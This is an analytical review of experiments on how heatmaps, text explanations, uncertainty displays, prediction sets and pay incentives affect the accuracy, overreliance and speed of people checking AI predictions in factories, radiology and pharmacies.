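The factory experiment took place in 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample each judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which (14%) had a defect such as a missing component. Everyone saw the board, a reference photograph of a faultless one, and the software's quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board differed from faultless ones. The workers knew that the software could make mistakes, but not how often.

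Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for workers who saw only the software's score. Their balanced accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 88.6%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points. The software alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers who saw only its score would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted all of its predictions.

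Converting the published rates into average counts per person shows where the mistakes came from, both here and in the radiology experiment.

| Mistakes per person | Software alone | Person with score | Person with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved (of 28) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sound boards rejected (of 172) | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| X-rays with a lesion missed (of 7) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
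| X-rays without a lesion reported as having one (of 43) | 3 | 14 | 10 |

The software made 5 mistakes on the 200 boards. Workers with only the score made about 13 each, and workers with the heatmap made about 3. Nearly all of this difference comes from boards that the software had judged correctly. Workers with only the score overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions, while those with heatmaps overruled 1.4%.

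Heatmaps also helped workers catch the software's errors. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions (126 of 130), compared with 86.4% (95 of 110) for workers without them. The difference is statistically significant, but each worker saw only 5 wrong predictions, so those with heatmaps made only about half a mistake fewer on them. They made ten fewer mistakes each on the correct predictions, which they overruled less often.

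A low score indicated that a board might have a defect, but not where. The average worker who saw only the score approved 5 defective boards, at least 3 of which the software had correctly flagged. These workers probably looked for the defect, failed to find it and concluded that the software was wrong. The heatmap showed workers a spot to compare with the reference photograph.

At about 5 seconds per board, each worker spent roughly a quarter of an hour on the 200 boards. With heatmaps, workers reduced the number of mistakes from 5 to 3, but without heatmaps they increased it from 5 to 13.

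### Radiologists accepted more of the errors

The second experiment was the 2024 online test with 50 chest X-rays. All 113 American radiologists had the software's score, and 52 of them also had a Grad-CAM heatmap.

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmap group's higher balanced accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The heatmap group reported a lesion on about 10 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays, compared with 14 in the other group. This could spare some patients a CT scan, but the reduction in a hospital would probably be smaller. Radiologists could not report lesions nearly this readily at work, where lung nodules appear on roughly one X-ray in 500, according to the supplement to the Senoner and colleagues preprint.

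The drop in caught errors, from 57.7% (176 of 305 decisions) without heatmaps to 50.8% (132 of 260) with them, is less certain than the drop in false alarms. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. If the decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, but they probably are not, because they all concern the same five X-rays. This is weak evidence that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, and no evidence that heatmaps made them better. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless attribute the improvement to experts following correct predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often, although experts overruled wrong predictions more often only in the factory.

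One possible reason is that faultless boards of a given type all look the same, whereas healthy chests vary a great deal. Senoner and colleagues cite this contrast as their reason for repeating only the circuit-board task with untrained people. A worker can check a hot spot on a board against the reference photograph, but a radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow under a hot spot on an X-ray is a lesion or a blood vessel.

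### What the time measurements could miss

In the factory, the median decision took 4.88 seconds with a heatmap and 5.01 without. Among the radiologists, it took 10.29 seconds with a heatmap and 10.71 without. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Ranges calculated from the published test statistics run from 1 second faster to 0.7 seconds slower per board with a heatmap, and from 2.5 seconds faster to 1.7 seconds slower per X-ray.

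A median also doesn't reflect how slow the slowest cases are. If heatmaps had prompted a one-minute check on 10 of the 200 boards, they would have added 10 minutes to the session, but the worker's median time would hardly have changed. These occasional long checks determine whether a display breaks even.

The time limit could also have hidden a slowdown caused by heatmaps. Everyone had 35 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who ran out of time, as they had announced in advance. If most of those people had been using heatmaps, the published times would make heatmaps look faster than they were. According to the supplement from Senoner and colleagues, five of the six factory workers who ran out of time had only the score, while both of the radiologists who ran out had heatmaps. When the researchers included these people, the heatmaps' advantage in balanced accuracy rose from 7.7 to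 8.1 points in the factory and fell from 4.7 to 4.5 among the radiologists. They did not repeat the comparison of times. Doing so would probably have moved the factory result in favour of heatmaps and the radiology result against them, though with so few people neither shift would mean much.

The participants also answered questions based on the NASA Task Load Index, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Factory, score | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score | Radiologists, with heatmap |
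|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.41 | 3.54 | 3.80 | 3.73 |
| Feeling hurried | 3.59 | 3.92 | 2.76 | 3.16 |
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.36 |
| Frustration and stress | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.91 |

The heatmaps did not make the work feel easier. People felt slightly more hurried with them in both experiments, but the spread in individual ratings was three or four times the difference between the averages, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

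Heatmaps did raise the factory workers' opinion of the software, although its predictions were identical. Asked how well it had performed compared with their expectations, they rated it 6.08 out of 7 with heatmaps and 5.00 without. The radiologists' ratings were the same with or without heatmaps. A session of at most 35 minutes cannot show whether a higher opinion of the software would lead to complacency after months of use.

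Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so they cannot show whether the software saved time. Senoner and colleagues did include such a group when they gave the circuit-board task to 430 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score, and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. They compared times only between the two AI displays, and people took about 4.5 seconds with each. Even with heatmaps, these people were considerably less accurate than the software alone, so having them review its output lowered accuracy.

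Siemens funded one of the researchers, and the published article lists a present address at EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers. The researchers state in the preprint that the funders had no control over the research. They also registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules before the experiments, which limited their ability to select favourable results.

### Marked regions, comparison images and biased models

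Different explanations of the same prediction can take different amounts of time to use. In 2022, an online experiment with 220 American physicians, most of them in training, compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays: a box around the suspicious region, and a second X-ray showing a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Each physician judged eight patients, with advice that radiologists had written to imitate an AI system. The advice was wrong for two of the eight.

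When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. They also spent less time considering the advice with boxes, about 19 seconds compared with 23. Boxes helped most with two findings that are easy to confirm once someone points to them. With boxes, 97% of physicians recognized a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), compared with 80% with comparison images, and 64% recognized a broken rib, compared with 46%.

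When the advice was wrong, 23.6% of diagnoses were correct with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images. There were too few of these cases to tell whether accuracy was really lower with boxes. But physicians agreed with boxed advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong, and they spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice. Some of the four seconds saved may therefore be time they should have spent checking the advice. The experiment also cannot show whether boxes save time compared with a prediction alone, because every physician saw one of the two explanations.

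Explanations should be most useful when a model has a systematic flaw, because a heatmap centred on an irrelevant part of the image could reveal the flaw. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a survey experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions and X-rays. Adding explanations to ordinary models' predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

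Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased explanations made clinicians distrust the sound ones as well, which would explain why the gain of 1.5 points was smaller than the one they found. This is plausible, but hospitals can also end up with flawed models. If a few bad explanations are enough to remove most of the benefit, an experiment without bad explanations will overestimate how much heatmaps help in practice.

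### Text explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of displaying chest X-ray predictions: with a text explanation, a heatmap, both, or neither. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 per display, with the displays in random order. For each X-ray, the system suggested one finding, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

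Explanations took longer to use the more they contained:

| Display | Seconds per X-ray | Added time per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 36.0 | |
| With heatmap | 39.6 | 60 minutes |
| With text | 42.8 | 113 minutes |
| With both | 43.1 | 118 minutes |

Despite this extra time, accuracy averaged over all cases did not differ significantly between the four displays. Some of the added time may come from the study's design, because participants had to rate how useful each explanation was. Kayser and colleagues included this rating partly to make people engage with the explanations. Busy clinicians might skip the text to save time, but they would also miss any useful information in it.

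The averages combine opposite effects for right and wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants shown only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those shown heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those shown both. They agreed with the system in 67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. These differences are statistically significant only before correction for the number of comparisons, so their exact sizes deserve little weight, but they all suggest overreliance on text.

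Participants nevertheless liked the text display best on average and the heatmap display least, below having no explanation. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier. A hospital that chose a display by asking its staff could easily pick the text display, which takes almost seven seconds longer per X-ray and makes wrong suggestions harder to spot.

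Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can contain correct information even when the prediction is wrong. For example, it might correctly describe a hazy patch in the lower left lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is an infection. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate explanation, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with it than when they had no explanation. Poor explanations led people to doubt correct suggestions.

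Bayes' rule shows when reading an explanation can help someone judge a prediction:

odds that the prediction is right after reading = odds before × (a / b),

where a is the share of right predictions with a sound-looking explanation and b is the share of wrong predictions with one. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3, and that explanations look sound for 80% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones. A sound-looking explanation then raises the chance that the prediction is right to 82%, and a poor one lowers it to 44%. If explanations look sound for 80% of both, a sound-looking one leaves the chance at 70%, and so does a poor one. Reading them more carefully would not help, unless it revealed differences that the reader had overlooked.

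Combining text and heatmaps worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion. Participants given both were then 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation. When quality and correctness did not match, they were 3.9 points less accurate, a difference just short of significance. Reviewers can't know in advance which kind of case they have. Kayser and colleagues also chose cases with an even spread of good and bad explanations, so a system whose explanations are usually bad when its predictions are wrong could do better than their average suggests.

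### Time savings that depend on the comparison

Whether a heatmap saves time depends on what it is compared with. In a 2021 study of keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, AI support slowed novice readers, and explanatory maps reduced the slowing. If the researchers had compared only the two AI displays, they would have found that the maps saved time but missed that the AI had slowed the novices. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists in Zug and the United States compared only AI displays, so they can't show whether the AI itself slowed people.

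The order in which people use the displays can also produce a saving. In a 2026 study of Grad-CAM heatmaps for lung images, three readers always worked with the heatmap second. By then they had practised the task, and a second reading of the same images would also benefit from memory. The measured difference is the sum of two effects:

measured saving = saving from the heatmap + saving from going second.

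Suppose readers take 40 seconds per image in the first round and 33 in the second, with the heatmap. If practice alone makes them 8 seconds faster, the heatmap has slowed them by 1 second per image, yet it would appear to have made them 7 seconds faster. Random ordering, as in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, or separate groups, as in the one by Senoner and colleagues, would solve this problem. Using more images would not, because every image would carry the same bias.

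Three readers are also too few to say much about readers in general. Even if a heatmap had no effect and each reader were equally likely to be faster or slower with it, all three would be faster one time in eight.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Better designs would remove some of the disagreement between these studies, but probably not all of it. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of checking it, and tested this with mazes. In easy mazes, which people can solve about as quickly as they can study an explanation, explanations did little to reduce overreliance. In hard mazes, an explanation that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced overreliance. Larger rewards for correct answers also made people rely less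 on the AI's wrong answers.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. A heatmap or a ranking of input features describes how the system reached its answer, but the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is correct, and checking that may require redoing the whole task.

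The trade-off can be written down. Let r be the time to redo a case from scratch, v the time to check the prediction with the help of the explanation, ε the system's error rate, and L the harm from an uncaught error, measured in the same units of time. Assume that checking always reveals an error and that redoing the case always corrects it. The reviewer then has three options:

- accept the prediction, at an expected cost of ε·L
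- redo the case, at a cost of r
- check the explanation and redo the case only if it fails, at an expected cost of v + ε·r.

Checking the explanation is the cheapest option if

v < (1 − ε)·r and v < ε·(L − r).

In an invented example, redoing a case takes 60 seconds, the system is wrong 5% of the time, and an uncaught error wastes an hour. If the explanation lets the reviewer check a prediction in 10 seconds, the expected time is 13 seconds per case, compared with 60 for redoing everything and 180 for accepting everything. If the explanation instead takes 5 seconds to read and doesn't help, so that the reviewer still needs the full 60, checking takes 65 seconds and a careful reviewer would be better off without the explanation. If an uncaught error wastes only 2 minutes, accepting every prediction loses an average of 6 seconds per case, and even a 10-second check isn't worth the time.

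The assumption that checking reveals every error is optimistic. A reviewer who mistakes a plausible explanation for proof also has a small v, and will review quickly but miss errors. Some of the physicians who quickly agreed with boxed advice may have recognized a broken rib once the box showed them where to look, while others may have accepted the box itself as evidence.

This account fits the circuit boards well. Workers could quickly check a marked spot against the reference photograph, and those with heatmaps became better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. On chest X-rays, the heatmap shortens the search, but the radiologist still has to judge the shadow. That could help people follow correct predictions without helping them catch errors, which is what Senoner and colleagues observed. Text can be even worse, because checking a sentence about an X-ray means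 reading it and then examining the X-ray anyway. However, none of these experiments varied only the effort of checking, so this account rests mainly on the maze experiments.

In a 2025 experiment, sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the AI's prediction, and 14.3 days when explanations were added. The further improvement from explanations was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with them than without. Almost all of the benefit came from the prediction itself, which takes only a moment to read. This kind of prediction is especially hard to verify. An explanation can draw attention to relevant parts of a scan, but it is hard to see how it would let someone confirm an estimate of 150 days rather than 160.

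*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, also concluded that heatmaps can improve performance but often have no effect or make it worse. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI, for instance by working out what it had responded to. This would make sense if heatmaps mostly provide information about the AI. The difference also means that successful tests with engineers debugging a model are weak evidence that the same heatmaps will help radiologists work faster.

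If explanations are hard to verify, a system could instead show evidence that people can judge for themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si and colleagues asked people to fact-check claims using either a language model's explanation or passages retrieved from a reference source. People were faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing both together gave no clear advantage over passages alone, despite the extra reading. The passages took longer because people had to work out the answer themselves, which also protected them from the model's mistakes. Passages could therefore be the better choice for reviewers whose main job is to catch errors.

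## Experiments that add an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate directly indicates whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, which reviewers given only an explanation must work out themselves. If the estimate is good, they can review confident predictions quickly and spend more effort on doubtful ones. Lester and colleagues ran a trial to test whether pharmacists do this, measuring both their accuracy and the time they took.

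### Faster decisions and more rejected bottles

The trial ran online from January to May 2023. The pharmacists did 100 checks with AI and 100 without it, each time comparing a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the prescribed drug. Half of them saw a histogram next to the checklist. A tall green peak meant the network's predictions agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant they did not.

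The system misidentified the pill in 21 of the 100 bottles, but its advice was wrong for only 18. The other three bottles held the wrong drug, and the system mistook it for a different wrong drug, so it still correctly recommended rejection.

Converting the published percentages into counts shows where the two groups made errors. The average times in the last row are weighted by number of cases.

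| What the system advised | Decisions per group | Mistakes, checklist only | Mistakes, with histogram | Seconds, checklist only | Seconds, with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct fill | 900 | 7 | 53 | 5.08 | 4.82 |
| Reject a wrong fill | 330 | 27 | 13 | 6.33 | 5.41 |
| Reject a correct fill | 240 | 45 | 33 | 9.28 | 7.61 |
| Accept a wrong fill | 30 | 7 | 5 | 7.72 | 5.80 |
| All cases | 1,500 | 86 | 104 | 6.08 | 5.42 |

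The article's text lists the four pairs of times without labels, so their order in the table is partly inferred. The pairs for the two "reject" rows are fairly clear, but those for the two "accept" rows could be swapped. Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists judged wrong fills faster with the histogram than without AI, and that the checklist alone never made them faster than they were without AI. If 4.82 and 5.08 seconds belonged to the wrong fills, the time without AI on those fills would have to be both above 5.41 seconds and no more than 5.08, which is impossible. The order in the table avoids this contradiction, but the argument would fail if "never faster" only meant that no difference was statistically significant.

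By the same reasoning, pharmacists without AI took about 5 seconds to check a correctly filled bottle, the most common kind. Even with the histogram, the system therefore saved them at most a quarter of a second on each of these bottles.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram made decisions faster and protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong fill. The first claim fits all four rows. However, the pharmacists with the histogram were also younger, at about 36 years on average compared with 43, and only one of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Younger people tend to respond faster on a computer. Each pharmacist's own times without AI would be the natural correction:

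effect of the histogram = (time with AI − time without AI, histogram group) − (time with AI − time without AI, checklist group).

The published comparison instead treats work without AI as a single third condition. The statistical model gives each pharmacist a personal baseline, which should remove some of the effect of the age difference, but with 15 people per group it's hard to be confident that the display caused the 0.7-second gap.

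The second claim rests on 25 correct decisions out of 30 in one group and 23 out of 30 in the other. Even if the histogram had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. The evidence is stronger if all the wrong fills are counted, whatever the system advised, because the histogram group missed 18 of 360 while the checklist group missed 34.

### A lower threshold for rejecting

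The histogram group also rejected 86 correctly filled bottles, compared with 52 in the checklist group. Catching more faults while raising more false alarms is usually a sign of a lower threshold for rejecting. The pooled counts give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.1 with the histogram and 3.0 with the checklist alone. The histogram seems to have made pharmacists more willing to reject bottles without making them noticeably better at telling correctly filled bottles from misfilled ones.

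The researchers similarly suggest that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the system could be wrong, and that pharmacists, who tend to dislike ambiguity, responded by rejecting more bottles regardless of the system's advice. The histogram made them more cautious about sound cases as well as doubtful ones, whereas an uncertainty warning would ideally raise caution only about the doubtful ones.

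Pharmacists working without AI caught 81.2% of the wrong fills and accepted 94.6% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the AI's basic advice. This comparison is rougher than the one between the two displays, because the half without AI used different bottles and everyone saw them in a fixed order.

It also changes the interpretation of the 53 needless rejections in the first row of the table. Pharmacists rejected 5.4% of correct fills without AI, 0.8% when the checklist correctly recommended acceptance, and 5.9% with the histogram. The checklist had removed most of the needless rejections, and with the histogram they returned to about the rate without AI.

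Pharmacists nevertheless trusted the system more with the histogram, according to Lester and colleagues.

### What a recheck costs

The researchers timed each review only until the pharmacist pressed "accept" or "reject". In a pharmacy, someone has to examine a rejected bottle again, so the time saved on screen has to be weighed against the time this recheck takes. The calculation below uses the trial's figures, but the researchers did not make it themselves or measure how long a recheck takes.

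For every 100 correct fills that the system rightly approves, the histogram saves 100 × 0.26 = 26 seconds. It also raises the number of needless rejections from 0.8 to 5.9, or by about 5. The saving disappears if

recheck time > 26 / 5.1 ≈ 5 seconds.

Picking up a bottle and opening it takes longer than that. If the unlabelled times should be in the reverse order, the saving is 192 seconds and the limit rises to about 38 seconds, which might be just enough for a quick second look.

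The histogram does better over the trial's full mix of 100 bottles. It saved about 66 seconds and added a little over two needless rejections, so it would save time overall if each recheck took less than 29 seconds. But 40% of the 66 seconds came from the 16 bottles where the system raised a false alarm, and false alarms would be much rarer in practice because the researchers lowered the system's accuracy for the trial.

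An average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. Suppose that 1.5% of them are wrong fills and that the system misclassifies 1.54% of the correct ones, matching its normal accuracy of 98.46%. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, the histogram would save them about 6 minutes a week, but they would needlessly reject 59 more correct fills and catch 0.8 more wrong ones. If each recheck took one minute, the pharmacy would lose about 53 minutes a week overall, or a little over an hour for each extra wrong fill caught.

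The extra checks could still be a good use of time, since the wrong medicine can put a patient in hospital. Lester and colleagues make this argument and consider the checks worthwhile. Their figures support using the histogram for safety more than for saving labour.

Pharmacists might well behave differently with the more accurate system. They would see more tall green peaks and could learn to accept them without hesitation, which would reduce the rechecks. Wrong fills would also be much rarer than in the trial, where they made up 24% of bottles, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

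### Where the pharmacists looked

The researchers also recorded the pharmacists' eye movements through their webcams. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed these recordings in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* and judged the histogram much less favourably. Pharmacists who had it looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds both for those with only the checklist and for those without AI. Tsai and colleagues interpret the extra time as a cognitive burden and favour the checklist alone, while the article on decisions and reaction times favours the histogram. The two articles share several authors and draw on the same 30 people.

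People may look longer at the pills because the display confused them or because it prompted them to check the evidence, as a safety reviewer should. The average length of a single look, which the researchers treat as a sign of mental load, was about 0.22 seconds in every condition. This gives little support to the idea that the histogram made each look more mentally demanding.

The recordings also give a rough value for e, the time needed to read a display. Pharmacists spent a median of 0.27 seconds on the histogram and slightly less time on the checklist when the histogram was there. Because the histogram took so little time to read, most of any time it adds to a review would come from the checks it prompts. In about half of the trials, pharmacists looked at the histogram last before deciding. They looked last at the filled bottle in two-thirds of trials without AI, but in only a quarter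 with the histogram. Some pharmacists may have used the histogram to confirm a decision they had already made.

Longer looks are difficult to reconcile with faster decisions. With the histogram, the median times for all the regions add up to about 1.9 seconds, while an average decision took 5.4 seconds. Summing medians is not strictly valid, but much of the decision time clearly fell outside the looks that the analysis counted. Tsai and colleagues also excluded trials with unusually long looks, to remove tracking failures. They dropped 7% of the trials with the histogram, 9% of those with only the checklist and 18% of those without AI. Some of these may have been trials in which the bottle really puzzled people.

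Wrong advice had a larger effect than the histogram. Pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. They evidently noticed a problem in many of these cases, although they may also have looked longer because the bottles a network gets wrong are harder for people too.

According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, the primary outcomes were cognitive effort (measured by eye movements), accuracy and change in trust, and reaction time was secondary. The entry dates from January 2025, over a year and a half after the last pharmacist took part, so it can't show that the researchers chose these outcomes before they saw the data.

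### Advice that appears only on disagreement

One way to avoid the reading time is to show advice only when the reviewer and the system disagree. Much of the same team tested this with 50 pharmacists in 2024 (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*). They compared a checklist that was always visible with a message that appeared only after a pharmacist's decision contradicted the system's prediction. The pharmacist could then confirm or change the decision.

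At the error rates from the earlier trial, such a message would appear on about 7% of correct fills. In most of these cases, the pharmacist would be about to reject a good bottle, so the message could prevent a recheck. In the rest, the system would interrupt a pharmacist who was right.

When the system wrongly interrupted a pharmacist who had accepted a correct fill, trust fell about 2 points more, on a 0-to-100 scale, than when the always-visible checklist made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues report changes in trust rather than time or accuracy, so it is unclear whether the messages would save work. The experiment varied only the timing of the advice and did not test the histogram.

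### Three zones for mammograms

An uncertainty estimate can be simplified into a zone label that gives reviewers an instruction. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of such a label by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do, presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026. The label classified the AI's assessment of a mammogram as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. The uncertain label came with advice to radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

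Radiologists found 61.7% of cancers without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the zone label, though the summary at the top of Hall's article gives 93% for the last figure. The negative predictive value, the share of exams called clear that were free of cancer, was 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6%, respectively. The differences in specificity, in the share of positive calls that were right and in overall AUC were not significant. The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a random exam with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without.

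These gains are very large, but the test included a much larger share of cancers than ordinary screening does. A negative predictive value of 66.4% means that about one in three exams that radiologists called clear contained a cancer, which can only happen if a large share of all the exams did. In a screening programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, and assuming a specificity of 76%, raising sensitivity from 61.7% to 95% would raise the negative predictive value from 99.75% to 99.97%. The women whose cancers were found would benefit just as much, but the gain in negative predictive value would be about 0.2 percentage points instead of 28.

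It is also odd that radiologists detected an additional third of the cancers while neither specificity nor the AUC changed significantly. If they had simply become more willing to call an exam positive, specificity should have fallen. If they had become better at recognizing cancer, the AUC should have risen. The study may have been too small to detect either change. The three sensitivities exactly match 37, 44 and 57 correct decisions out of 60, though larger numbers could produce the same percentages. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the approach needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

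The report gives no reading times. A zone label could save time if radiologists read exams in the two reliable zones more quickly. In the uncertain zone, they have to do the whole job themselves and also read the label. The net effect depends on how many exams are in each zone and on whether radiologists look less closely at exams labeled "reliable". If they do, any mistakes in those exams become harder to catch.

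### Radiologists who received probabilities

Probabilities contain more information than zones, but reviewers have to know how to combine them with their own judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

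The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's probabilities did not improve accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists also took longer when they saw the probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent when both came from the same image. Bayes' rule shows why the second mistake matters. If the radiologist and the AI have independent evidence, then

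odds of disease = prior odds × radiologist's evidence × AI's evidence.

In an invented example, 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and judges that it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or 40%. If the AI independently finds evidence of the same strength, the odds become 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the AI responded only to the same shadow, the probability should stay at 40%. A radiologist who always counts the AI's evidence at half strength (multiplying the odds by the square root of 6) would say 62% in both cases, which is too low when the AI's evidence is independent and too high when it isn't.

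A radiologist who sees only the AI's probability can't tell which of these cases applies. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because even a perfectly calibrated probability can add nothing to what the radiologist already knows. When the AI is unsure, its prediction should ideally leave the radiologist's opinion almost unchanged, but people may shift their estimates towards 50% simply because that figure is on the screen.

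Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the AI's probabilities. This is a form of routing, which would use the uncertainty estimate without anyone having to read it.

### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction sets show uncertainty by listing more candidates, so the reviewer does not have to interpret a probability. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared them with fixed-length lists in a randomized experiment. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. The fixed lists were the same length for easy and hard cases, so their length did not indicate the system's confidence.

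The variable length of conformal sets could also save time. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people read every candidate, spending 4 seconds on each, and that 100 images produce 70 sets with one label, 20 with three and 10 with eight. Reading all 210 candidates would take 14 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for fixed lists of three. The ten hardest images would take up 38% of the time with conformal sets, compared with 10% with fixed lists.

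Prediction sets have a less consistent advantage over a single prediction. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that for easy images, people did no better with prediction sets than with the system's top answer or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets were most useful for images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because reviewers need the most help with unfamiliar images, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies to those images.

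A stricter design forces people to choose an answer from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found in a large online experiment that people were more accurate under this rule than when they could also choose an answer outside the set. Under the rule,

accuracy = share of sets that contain the truth × accuracy in choosing from those sets.

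Raising the coverage of prediction sets, meaning the share that contain the correct answer, can make people less accurate because it also makes the sets longer. If 90% of sets contain the correct answer and people pick it from those sets 88% of the time, they are right in 79% of cases. If coverage rises to 98% but people then pick the correct answer only 78% of the time when it is in the set, accuracy falls to 76%.

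This rule would be hard to accept in medicine because it prevents a radiologist from giving the right diagnosis whenever the set leaves it out, even if the radiologist can see it plainly. The participants in these three experiments were also mostly members of the public doing short online tasks. Specialists have more knowledge that the model lacks, so a restricted list could reduce their accuracy more.

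### Pay, effort and stated confidence

Reviewers can understand an uncertainty estimate perfectly well and still decide that acting on it is not worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, formalize this choice. Let P_AI be the AI's stated chance of being right, P_H the person's chance of being right when working alone, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. Accepting the AI's answer pays off when

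P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs 4 pence, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. The last term is then 1/10, so someone who would be right 80% of the time gains by accepting any AI answer with at least 70% confidence. This person understands the confidence figure and uses it sensibly, but still accepts some answers that are less likely to be right than their own. The 10-point gap shrinks when the stakes are higher or independent work is easier.

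The researchers tested whether a change in pay could offset this, with 180 people who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and could accept the answer or work alone. For each correct answer, a third of the participants earned 6 pence, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked alone. The rest earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked alone on a photograph where the AI was not confident. All three groups saw the confidence levels, so the experiment can't show how seeing them affects accuracy or time.

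| | Same pay for any correct answer | Bonus for all independent work | Bonus only when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers in five minutes (calculated) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The targeted bonus shifted effort to the intended photographs. People offered it accepted the AI's answer outright for 10% of photographs with a bonus and 45% of those without one. On photographs that people usually judge more accurately than the AI does, their accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under ordinary pay. But they worked more slowly and gave about one fewer correct answer in five minutes.

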